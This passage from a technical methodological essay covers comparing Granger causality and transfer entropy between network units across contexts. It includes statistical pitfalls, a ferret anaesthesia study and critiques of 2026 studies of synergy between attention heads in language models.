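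An invented example gives an idea of the sizes. Let each of 100 units be the sum of a shared signal and its own noise, all independent and with equal variances. Any two units then have a correlation of 0.5. Among steps with exactly the same average, the correlation is −1/99, or about −0.01. The average has removed the shared signal almost perfectly, and the collider bias that replaces it is much smaller. With ten units the correlation would be −1/9, or −0.11. (Wide intervals, like the seven above, would leave some of the shared signal in place.)

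A correlation of −0.01 corresponds to an F of about 0.0001, which is significant at the 5% level with about 38,000 independent rows. A language-model corpus can easily provide that many. Stetter and colleagues ranked the pairs instead of testing each against 0, and a bias that is about the same for all pairs barely changes a ranking. Their good results therefore show that conditioning helped overall, but they don't rule out selection bias. If a few very active units dominate the average, the bias will be larger for pairs that include them, which will distort the ranking too.

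These correlations are between values from the same time step. When the average comes from step t and the target from step t+1, the average also includes other units that drive the target, so it resembles the gate with a hidden input. Leaving the source and target out of the average removes their direct contribution but not their effect on the other units. Using a property of the supplied text instead of the average avoids the problem, if that property separates the same states nearly as well.

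### Equal mechanisms with unequal values

Even with unlimited data, Granger causality can differ between contexts when the mechanism does not. Suppose that

Y(t+1) = b·X(t) + noise

where X is independent from step to step. Then F = ln(1 + b²·var(X)/var(noise)), which depends on the slope b and on both variances.

| Case | Slope b | Variance of X | Variance of noise | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.223 |
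| Quieter source | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Noisier target | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.061 |
| Quieter source, steeper slope | 1.58 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.223 |

The quieter source cuts F to about a ninth of the reference value, even though a given change in X has the same effect on Y. In the last case, F equals the reference value even though the slope has more than tripled. F can also change because the source has become more or less redundant with the target's past.

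Standardising X separately in each context does not solve this. Rescaling X leaves F unchanged but changes the slope for the quieter source from 0.5 to 0.16, so a slope that is the same across contexts would look different. The analyst should use one scale for all contexts.

Several studies had found less transfer entropy between brain areas under anaesthesia, which many neuroscientists interpreted as a loss of long-range coupling. Wollstadt, Sellers and colleagues (2017), in *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects*, proposed instead that the source areas had less information to transfer. They recorded electrical activity in the primary visual cortex and prefrontal cortex of two ferrets, awake and under two concentrations of isoflurane.

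As the concentration rose, transfer entropy and signal entropy fell in both animals, and signal entropy fell more in prefrontal cortex. Transfer should fall most from prefrontal cortex if a loss of source information reduces transfer, and most toward it if a loss of incoming transfer reduces entropy. Wollstadt and colleagues found the larger drop in transfer from prefrontal to visual cortex, consistent with their hypothesis that a loss of source information reduces transfer. The difference between directions was clear in one ferret. In the other, it was significant in a model of the individual recording segments but not in their main test.

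They also checked the principle in a simulation. They shuffled segments of a target recording to destroy any real transfer, then added a smoothed and delayed source signal multiplied by 0.2. In one version the source signal came from an awake recording, and in the other from a recording under 1.0% isoflurane. The coupling was identical, but transfer entropy was significantly higher with the awake source. For discrete signals, there is a general limit behind this:

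T(X→Y) ≤ H(X(t) | Y(t)) ≤ H(X(t))

Transfer entropy cannot exceed the source's entropy, or even the part of that entropy that the target's past leaves unexplained.

Wollstadt and colleagues scaled every signal to unit variance before estimating, so the ferrets' lower entropy is distinct from the lower variance in the table. The signals became more regular and easier to predict from their own past. For transfer entropy, the analyst should therefore compare a unit's distribution and autocorrelation between contexts as well as its variance.

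The ferret study makes the alternative explanation credible but does not rule out decoupling. It had only two animals, anaesthesia was combined with a second drug, xylazine, and an unrecorded area such as the thalamus could have driven both recording sites. Wollstadt and colleagues suggest testing this by stimulating the neurons that connect the areas. *Measuring spectrally-resolved information transfer* later confirmed two-way transfer in one of these ferrets, but it used only recordings from the awake animal, so it did not retest the comparison with anaesthesia.

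Wollstadt (2017) warns in her dissertation, *Measuring Information Processing in Neural Data*, that treating a change in transfer entropy as evidence of a change in causal coupling may lead to wrong conclusions. By contrast, *A Bayesian method for inference of effective connectivity in brain networks* (2020) takes a change in a connection's Granger value between two brain scans to indicate a change in its strength, and proposes a paired t-test to detect it. In the first two cases in the table, that test could indicate a weaker connection when only the source had become quieter. The test would correctly detect a change in prediction, but a claim about the connection's strength requires the slope.

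### A procedure for comparing two contexts

No published procedure appears to compare lagged influence between units across gate values. The procedure below combines standard statistical methods with precautions from the studies above.

1. Decide whether the question is about the slope or about the predictive value of the source, and choose the slope or F accordingly.
2. Use the same candidate links, lags and predictors in both contexts.
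3. Match the samples.
4. Test the difference between the contexts directly, treating documents as the independent units.
5. Correct for the number of links.
6. Give an interval for each difference by resampling documents.

#### The same links and lags

If an algorithm chooses the predictors separately in each context, the two values of F measure different things, because Granger causality is relative to the chosen set of series. Any predictor or lag needed in either context should go into both regressions. Wollstadt and colleagues did this with the number of past values. The bias of their estimator depends on that number, so they used the largest number that any condition required, 15, for all conditions.

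They did choose the delay between source and target separately for each condition, since the signals' travel time between the areas might differ. For network units, a time step is one token in every context, so using the same set of lags for all contexts should normally be enough.

The list of candidate links should also be fixed before the comparison begins. If an analyst looks for links in code and then compares only those links between code and prose on the same documents, influence will tend to appear weaker in prose because some of the selected links were strong in code by chance. Selecting links on one set of documents and comparing them on another avoids this.

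#### Matched samples

The contexts should be similar in number of documents, number of effectively independent rows, and positions within the documents. Matching the number of rows removes most of the difference in finite-sample bias. If one context has far more data, the analyst can draw several random subsets of the right size and average the results, so that the comparison does not depend on a single draw. When Stetter and colleagues reran their analysis with matched amounts of data, a different context came out best, but detection generally fell because they used less data. It is therefore better to report both the full and the matched estimates.

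In a separate step, the analyst discards rows until X(t) has the same distribution in both contexts, then estimates again. Because X is a predictor, this selection does not bias the slope if the regression has the right form. In the example of the quieter source, matching both contexts to a source variance of 0.1 would give both an F of 0.025, removing the apparent difference.

Matching fails when the ranges don't overlap, for example if X is always between −3 and −1 in prose but always positive in code. The only way to test whether the link still works in prose is then to overwrite X.

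### Why "significant here, not there" is not a test

When a graph is estimated separately for each context, a link that is significant in only one graph is not necessarily context-specific. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* illustrates this with an invented trial of two drugs in mice. Drug A lengthens the time that the mice stay on a rotating rod by 25 seconds, with a standard error of 10, which is significant. Drug B adds 10 seconds with the same standard error, which is not significant. The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of about 14 if the trials are independent, so there is little evidence that A is better than B.

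The same error can produce large differences between influence graphs. Suppose two contexts have the same real links and each test detects a real link 80% of the time. If misses are independent between contexts, 32% of the real links will appear in one graph but not the other. At a detection rate of 50%, half will.

A quieter source can have the same effect. With 100 independent rows per context, the usual test compares 100·F with a threshold of 3.84. For the cases in the table, 100·F is 22.3 for the reference and 2.5 for the quieter source, so the link would be significant only in the reference context, although its slope is 0.5 in both.

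*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* adds that two results can both be significant and still differ greatly in size, so a link that appears in both graphs may differ in strength between contexts. It also describes a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game involving trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but no significant effect in a game involving only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

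This mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined how researchers decided whether males and females responded differently to a treatment. They tested the difference directly only 29% of the time. Otherwise, they most often relied on the effect being significant in one sex and not in the other.

### Testing the difference across documents

If each document belongs to a single context, the analyst can estimate the slope in both groups of documents, take the difference, and shuffle the context labels among the documents. The p-value is the share of relabellings that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Each document keeps all its rows in order, so the shuffle preserves autocorrelation. Ten documents in each context allow 184,756 label assignments, but four in each allow only 70, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value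 is then 0.029.

If every document contains both contexts, it is better to compare within documents. The analyst calculates each document's difference in slope, then randomly flips the signs of these differences, as in the earlier surrogate test for regressions. Properties that affect the slope equally in both strata of a document cancel out. This design suits gates, which usually open and close many times in one text. It works less well for F when the strata have different numbers of rows, because the smaller stratum has the larger upward bias, so the differences will not centre on 0.

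Shuffling individual tokens would treat neighbouring tokens as independent. Wollstadt and colleagues faced the same problem with short segments of neural recordings. In one ferret, each recording session gave about 430 segments, and segments from the same session were correlated at 0.35. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 430 such segments have an effective sample size of only about three. They therefore used one median value per session in their main test.

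When a second factor was present, they also shuffled labels only within the groups defined by that factor. To test the effect of the anaesthetic, for example, they shuffled its levels separately for each direction of transfer. An analyst comparing code with prose in two human languages should likewise shuffle the code and prose labels within each language. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake a difference between the languages for one between code and prose.

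### When shuffling the labels is invalid

Label shuffling assumes that the documents would be interchangeable if the context made no difference. This is stronger than assuming equal slopes, because it also requires equal variances and lengths, among other things.

The reference and quieter-source contexts both have a slope of 0.5, but with the same large number of independent rows in each, the estimate is much less precise where X hardly varies. Shuffling mixes the two kinds of document, so both shuffled groups have a source variance of about 0.55 and the shuffled differences in slope are too small. A test at the nominal 5% level then wrongly reports a difference about 26% of the time. Dividing each difference by a standard error that allows for unequal variances, both in the real data and after every shuffle, largely corrects this in big samples. Unequal variances matter less for sign reversals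 within documents, which only require the errors in the differences to be symmetric around 0.

Label shuffling is also invalid if documents are not independent, for example when several are versions of the same file or continuations of the same prompt. Those documents should share a label and be shuffled as a group.

If the gate is endogenous, shuffling its labels breaks the connection between the gate and its inputs, which also removes any effect of selection. In the earlier attention example, the slopes were 0.637 and −0.637 without any real influence, so their difference would be highly significant in such a test. The analyst has to deal with selection bias before comparing the contexts.

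### Many links and the size of each difference

There are 9,900 ordered pairs among 100 units, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 495 differences even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000005 per link. With ten documents in each context, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.000011, so no link could pass, however large its difference.

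A better use of the shuffles is to apply each relabelling to all the links at once and record only the largest standardised difference. The analyst repeats this, say, 1,000 times and accepts an observed difference only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. The chance of even one false difference is then about 5%, provided the shuffling is valid. This method also accounts for the dependence between links that share a source or target, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. Someone looking for candidates to test by intervention might prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false differences among those reported. This usually misses fewer real differences.

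The analyst can use a bootstrap to estimate how large a difference is, which a p-value doesn't show. Each repetition draws as many documents as there were originally, with replacement, and recomputes the slopes in both contexts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate interval. If a drawn document contains both contexts, the analyst should include both of its strata so that the comparison stays within documents. The analyst should also redraw any subsets used for matching in each repetition.

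Bootstrap intervals work better for slopes than for F. F is biased upward, so its interval would exclude 0 even when there is no link. The log ratio of errors on held-out documents avoids this. The bootstrap needs a fair number of documents. With only five, it would resample the same five texts and probably give intervals that are too narrow.

When the difference between two contexts is not significant, its interval shows whether the link has stayed about the same or there is too little data to tell. Suppose the slope is 0.5 in code. If the interval for the difference between code and prose runs from −0.03 to 0.04, the slope has hardly changed. If it runs from −0.6 to 0.5, the link could be unchanged or could have vanished in prose.

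### What to report with a graph

Readers need the following information to judge a difference between two graphs:

- **The context.** How the analyst defined it, at which token, and whether the source or target is among its inputs. For a gate, also its average value in each stratum.
- **The data.** The number of documents, rows and effectively independent rows in each context, before and after matching.
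- **The model.** The layers, lags and predictors, which should be the same in both graphs.
- **The source and the noise.** For each link, the range of X, the part of its variance that Y's past does not predict, and the residual variance, all separately by context.
- **The estimates.** The slope in common units and F or transfer entropy, with an interval for the difference between contexts.
- **The selection of links.** How many links the analyst tested, how they set the threshold, and which correction they used.
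- **The type of graph.** Whether it describes only the values seen in the context or also rests on the network's equations or on interventions.

Drawing each link as present or absent discards most of this information. A drawing of the comparison could instead mark each link as changed, unchanged within a stated margin, undecided for lack of data, or untestable because the source's values do not overlap between the contexts. The link with the interval from −0.6 to 0.5 would be undecided, and the link from the unit that is always below −1 in prose would be untestable.

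## Judging published measurements on language models

A single literature search found no studies that condition lagged influence on a network's own gates, but such work may exist under another name. Of the nearest studies, all from 2026, two measure time-lagged dependence between parts of a language model but ignore context. A third compares conditions but doesn't measure whether one unit's past predicts another's next value.

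### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded attention heads while a model wrote 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts. There were ten prompts in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue. They measured a head's activation at each token as the L2 norm (length) of its output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a model with expert routing, they recorded experts instead of heads.

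Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads. This method splits the information that a pair's joint state gives about its next joint state into 16 parts, of which they used two. Persistent synergy is information that only the two heads together carry, both before and after the step. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries alone at both times. They averaged both quantities over time and prompts, and then, for each head, over all the pairs that include it. They then ranked the heads on each quantity and subtracted one rank from the other.

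Heads in the middle layers scored as the most synergistic and those in early and late layers as the most redundant. This held for Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and for the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. In Pythia-1B, which has public training checkpoints, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually during training.

Persistent synergy and persistent redundancy have no direction, because swapping the two heads leaves both unchanged. Transfer entropy from one head to the other is the sum of four of the 16 parts, and those four include neither quantity. The recorded series would allow a directed estimate, but the published scores don't include one.

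#### What the averages and norms leave out

The six categories could have served as a context variable, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give no results by category. A pair of heads that scores 0.6 bits in one category and 0 in the other five averages 0.1 bits, the same as a pair that scores 0.1 bits in all six. Averaging over partners dilutes strong links further. In a model with 200 heads, one 1-bit link adds only 0.005 bits to a head's score. Ranking the heads also hides the size of any difference, since some head always comes first, however small its lead. To compare models, the team rescaled each model's layer profile to run from 0 to 1, which would make a slight difference between layers look as large as a big difference.

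The norm discards the direction of a head's output. Suppose a head writes a vector v after a singular subject and −v after a plural one. Later heads could depend entirely on this difference, but the norm is the same in both cases, so any measure based on it would be 0. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

A norm also partly depends on gating. A head's norm is large when its attention concentrates on a position with a large value vector, and small when its attention spreads over value vectors that cancel. The norms of two heads may therefore change together because both heads shift their attention at the same punctuation mark, regardless of the content they carry. For experts, the definition doesn't specify the value when the router doesn't choose the expert. If that value is 0, the series mostly reflects the routing.

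When a model generates its own text, any head can affect every head at the next step through the token channel described earlier. Generated text also complicates the training result, because a barely trained model produces nearly random text while a trained one produces sentences. If each Pythia checkpoint generated its own 100 tokens, the pattern could have emerged partly because the text changed. Running every checkpoint on the same supplied texts would show whether it did.

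#### The ablation and training experiments

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues avoided the problem of changing text in one of the interventions by giving the damaged model the text that the intact model had written. They switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. In all four models, the probabilities moved further than when heads were switched off in a random order. In a separate test, they added noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

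They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs of each. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of half made no significant difference. They suggest that synergy matters for generalisation but not for memorisation. However, they did not report a direct test of whether the advantage differs between the two methods, which also used different training data.

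In all these comparisons, the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a random selection covers the whole depth of the model, so the results may show only that middle layers matter more. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer.

### Reasoning traces and a score that rewards persistence

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* applies nearly the same method to answers to ten questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The main model, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote up to 2,048 tokens per question. Because it always chose the most probable next token, all the variation comes from the ten texts. A head's score is its persistent synergy minus its persistent redundancy, averaged over its partners.

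The score was again highest in the middle layers, but these stood out clearly only when the series included the output norms of attention as well as those of the feed-forward networks. With feed-forward norms alone, the score changed gradually with depth.

The formulas in the paper are complete enough to test on a simple case. They use minimum mutual information, which defines redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the heads give separately. Suppose the norms of two heads are independent Gaussian series, and each norm has a correlation of 0.6 with its own previous value. Neither head influences the other, and they have no common cause.

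Each head then gives 0.32 bits about the pair's next state, and together they give 0.64 bits. The minimum rule counts 0.32 bits as redundant, even though the heads provide information about different things. That leaves no unique information for either head, so the remaining 0.32 bits must count as synergy. The temporal version applies the same rule to the next state as well as the present one. It gives the following values, in bits:

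| Invented pair of heads | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy | Transfer entropy, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each persistent | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact copies, persistent | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

For two independent Gaussian series, persistent synergy is always twice the smaller of the amounts of information that each series gives about its own next value. A pair of heads can therefore score high because both norms are persistent, even if the norms are nearly unrelated to each other.

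The same calculation probably applies to the study of the synergistic core by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. Their paper gives the formula for I_min, the older redundancy measure, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the study as using minimum mutual information, and Rosas is an author of both papers. The problem remains with either measure, because I_min has the same flaw, as the earlier example of two independent bits showed.

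The middle-layer peak may still be real. Actual heads are not independent, since they all respond to the same text, and the ablations show that the selected heads matter. But the ablation results could also mean that the selected heads share little with the others, because such heads should be hard to replace whether or not they integrate information with them.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* also reports a head ablation on Gemma3-12B-IT. Removing the highest-scoring heads first reduced GSM8K accuracy the most, removing heads at random reduced it less, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first reduced it the least. The experiment left out the first and last layers, which reduces the influence of depth but doesn't eliminate it.

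A layer experiment in the same paper comes closer to a directed test of lagged influence, because it intervenes at earlier tokens and measures the effect at later ones. The researchers skipped one layer while the model read the prompt, restored it for the answer, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a middle layer tended to cause the largest changes. However, the experiment tested whole layers and didn't separate the results by context. If the altered model wrote its own answer, some of the change also came from differences in the answer's tokens.

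### Functional regimes in GPT-2-medium

Ugail and Howard (2026) focus on context in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*. They compared five conditions in GPT-2-medium, an early language model with 345 million parameters, using 15 runs of 256 generated tokens per condition. At every token they recorded 128 values from the hidden state. They combined two properties of the resulting series into one index: how close the persistence of the fluctuations comes to a level typical of the waking brain, and how much the synchrony between the series varies over time.

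| Condition | Mean index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.411 | 0.077 |
| Reasoning prompts, noise added to weights | 0.191 | 0.078 |
| Reasoning prompts, attention heads removed | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| Reasoning prompts, high sampling temperature | −0.194 | 0.063 |
| Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | −0.575 | 0.098 |

The paper reports that, after correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning differed significantly only from high-temperature sampling. However, its statistics are inconsistent. The means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a t value of about 7.9, but the paper gives 2.48. It would be unwise to rely on any of the significance tests until someone recalculates them from the raw data.

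Besides having a different task, the repetition runs used a lower temperature than the reasoning runs, and repetitive text should produce repetitive activations. Ugail and Howard recognise that differences in the output, such as its entropy, limit what they can attribute to reasoning. Each condition drew its 15 runs from only ten prompts, and they also note that runs sharing a prompt are not fully independent.

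The two damaged conditions show most clearly how generated text can affect the index. The recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, below the damage in blocks 20 to 23, so the damage could affect them only through the tokens the model wrote. Any real fall in the index from 0.411 to 0.167 or 0.191 therefore came from the text. In blocks 1 and 4 alone, removing heads from the top of the model was associated with a rise, from 0.196 to 0.444. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the damage can act through the text and recommend recording from the damaged blocks as well.

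The three studies compare as follows.

| | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | Ugail and Howard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Norms of heads or experts | Norms of heads, feed-forward networks or layers | 128 hidden-state values |
| Time axis | Generated tokens | Generated tokens | Generated tokens |
| Text | 60 prompts, 100 tokens each | 10 questions, up to 2,048 tokens each | 75 runs, 256 tokens each |
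| Measure | Persistent synergy and redundancy | Persistent synergy and redundancy | Persistence and changing synchrony |
| Compares contexts? | No | No | Yes |
| Estimates directed lagged influence between units? | No | No | No |
| Intervention | Ablation, noise, selective training | Head and layer ablation | Damage above the recorded blocks |

### Claims of emergence and causation

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This would replace loose talk of systems that are more than the sum of their parts with a claim that can be measured and refuted. To test the claim, researchers must choose the parts, the outcome, the time lag and the redundancy measure, and Riedl and Rosas say that these choices limit any conclusion. They recommend checking the result with a second redundancy measure and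 comparing it with shuffled data.

The shuffled data are essential. One of the described tests is whether two parts have positive synergy about their joint next state. Under minimum mutual information, the two independent heads above would pass with 0.32 bits of synergy. Shuffling one series in long blocks would preserve most of its persistence and give nearly the same value, showing that the 0.32 bits did not come from interaction.

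Their advice on comparing conditions agrees with the ferret study of anaesthesia. They warn that a difference in source entropy can look like a difference in synergy, and ask for matched shuffled data in each condition. Their example of a controlled comparison is an experiment by Riedl in which groups of ten language-model agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Riedl randomly assigned groups to plain instructions, to individual personas, or to personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Only the last condition clearly raised a measure of how well triplets of agents predicted the group's later error. Because the experimenter set the context, the agents' activity could not have influenced it in the way that a network's units influence a gate.

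Riedl and Rosas also rank evidence on a scale from detection through localisation, causal identification and control to prediction. They count the ablations of the synergistic heads as causal identification and the reinforcement-learning result as control. That seems too generous, because the ablations show that the heads are important but not that synergy is the reason. Depth or the lack of a substitute would predict the same result.

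Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, raise the general objection that "validation is not identification." A validation result shows what changed after an intervention, but identification also requires assumptions that explain why the change supports one particular mechanism. They cite work showing that overwriting one direction in a model's activations can change the output as expected even if the behaviour doesn't normally depend on that direction.

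They want interpretability papers to meet five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the causal effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if a key assumption fails.

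Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Five of the papers used a validation measure as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part. One person coded this hand-picked sample. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic metadata, which would rarely reveal one. The audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Disclosure still matters because readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

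For the synergistic core, such a list would include at least these assumptions:

- The norm captures the part of a head's output that matters.
- The score reflects interaction between heads, not just their persistence.
- Removing a synergistic head does more damage because of its synergy, not its depth.
- The layer pattern doesn't come from the text that each model happens to write.

### Reanalysing the synergy study by prompt category

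The series that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded would be enough to test the second assumption and look for differences between contexts. Prompt category is a suitable context variable because it is fixed before the model generates any tokens, so it cannot be a collider of the recorded activations. But it is a rough label, because a question about giving away 5 of 15 apples takes only a few tokens to answer, and the rest of a 100-token response may have little to do with arithmetic. Prompts in some categories also share their opening words, so a difference between categories might come from the wording.

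The analysis would have five steps:

1. Calculate persistent synergy and redundancy in bits for each pair of heads and each prompt, and keep all 60 results.
2. Create mismatched pairs, taking the first head's series from one prompt and the second head's from another prompt in the same category, at the same token positions. This preserves each head's persistence but removes any interaction between the two.
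3. Subtract the mismatched scores from the real ones, then average the differences by layer and category.
4. For a small set of pairs chosen in advance, estimate transfer entropy in both directions. Each category has ten responses with 99 one-step transitions each, or 990 in total.
5. Compare categories by shuffling their labels among whole prompts.

The second step could change the interpretation of the study most. If mismatched pairs show the same middle-layer peak in synergy as real pairs, the peak does not require interaction between heads. The synergistic core would then be a set of layers with persistent and largely separate norms. The ablations would still show that these layers matter, but no longer that they matter because they integrate information.

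If real pairs instead exceed mismatched ones only in the two open-ended writing categories, the core would depend on the kind of text. A ranking averaged over all six categories would also be a doubtful guide to which heads to train for mathematics, since only ten of the 60 prompts involve numerical reasoning. A similar excess in every category, with narrow intervals, would support the published interpretation better than the average does.

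Conditioning on a gate would require new recordings, because the norms do not include the attention weights. It would also require text from another source, because replaying the models' own responses would not remove the bias that generated tokens introduce.
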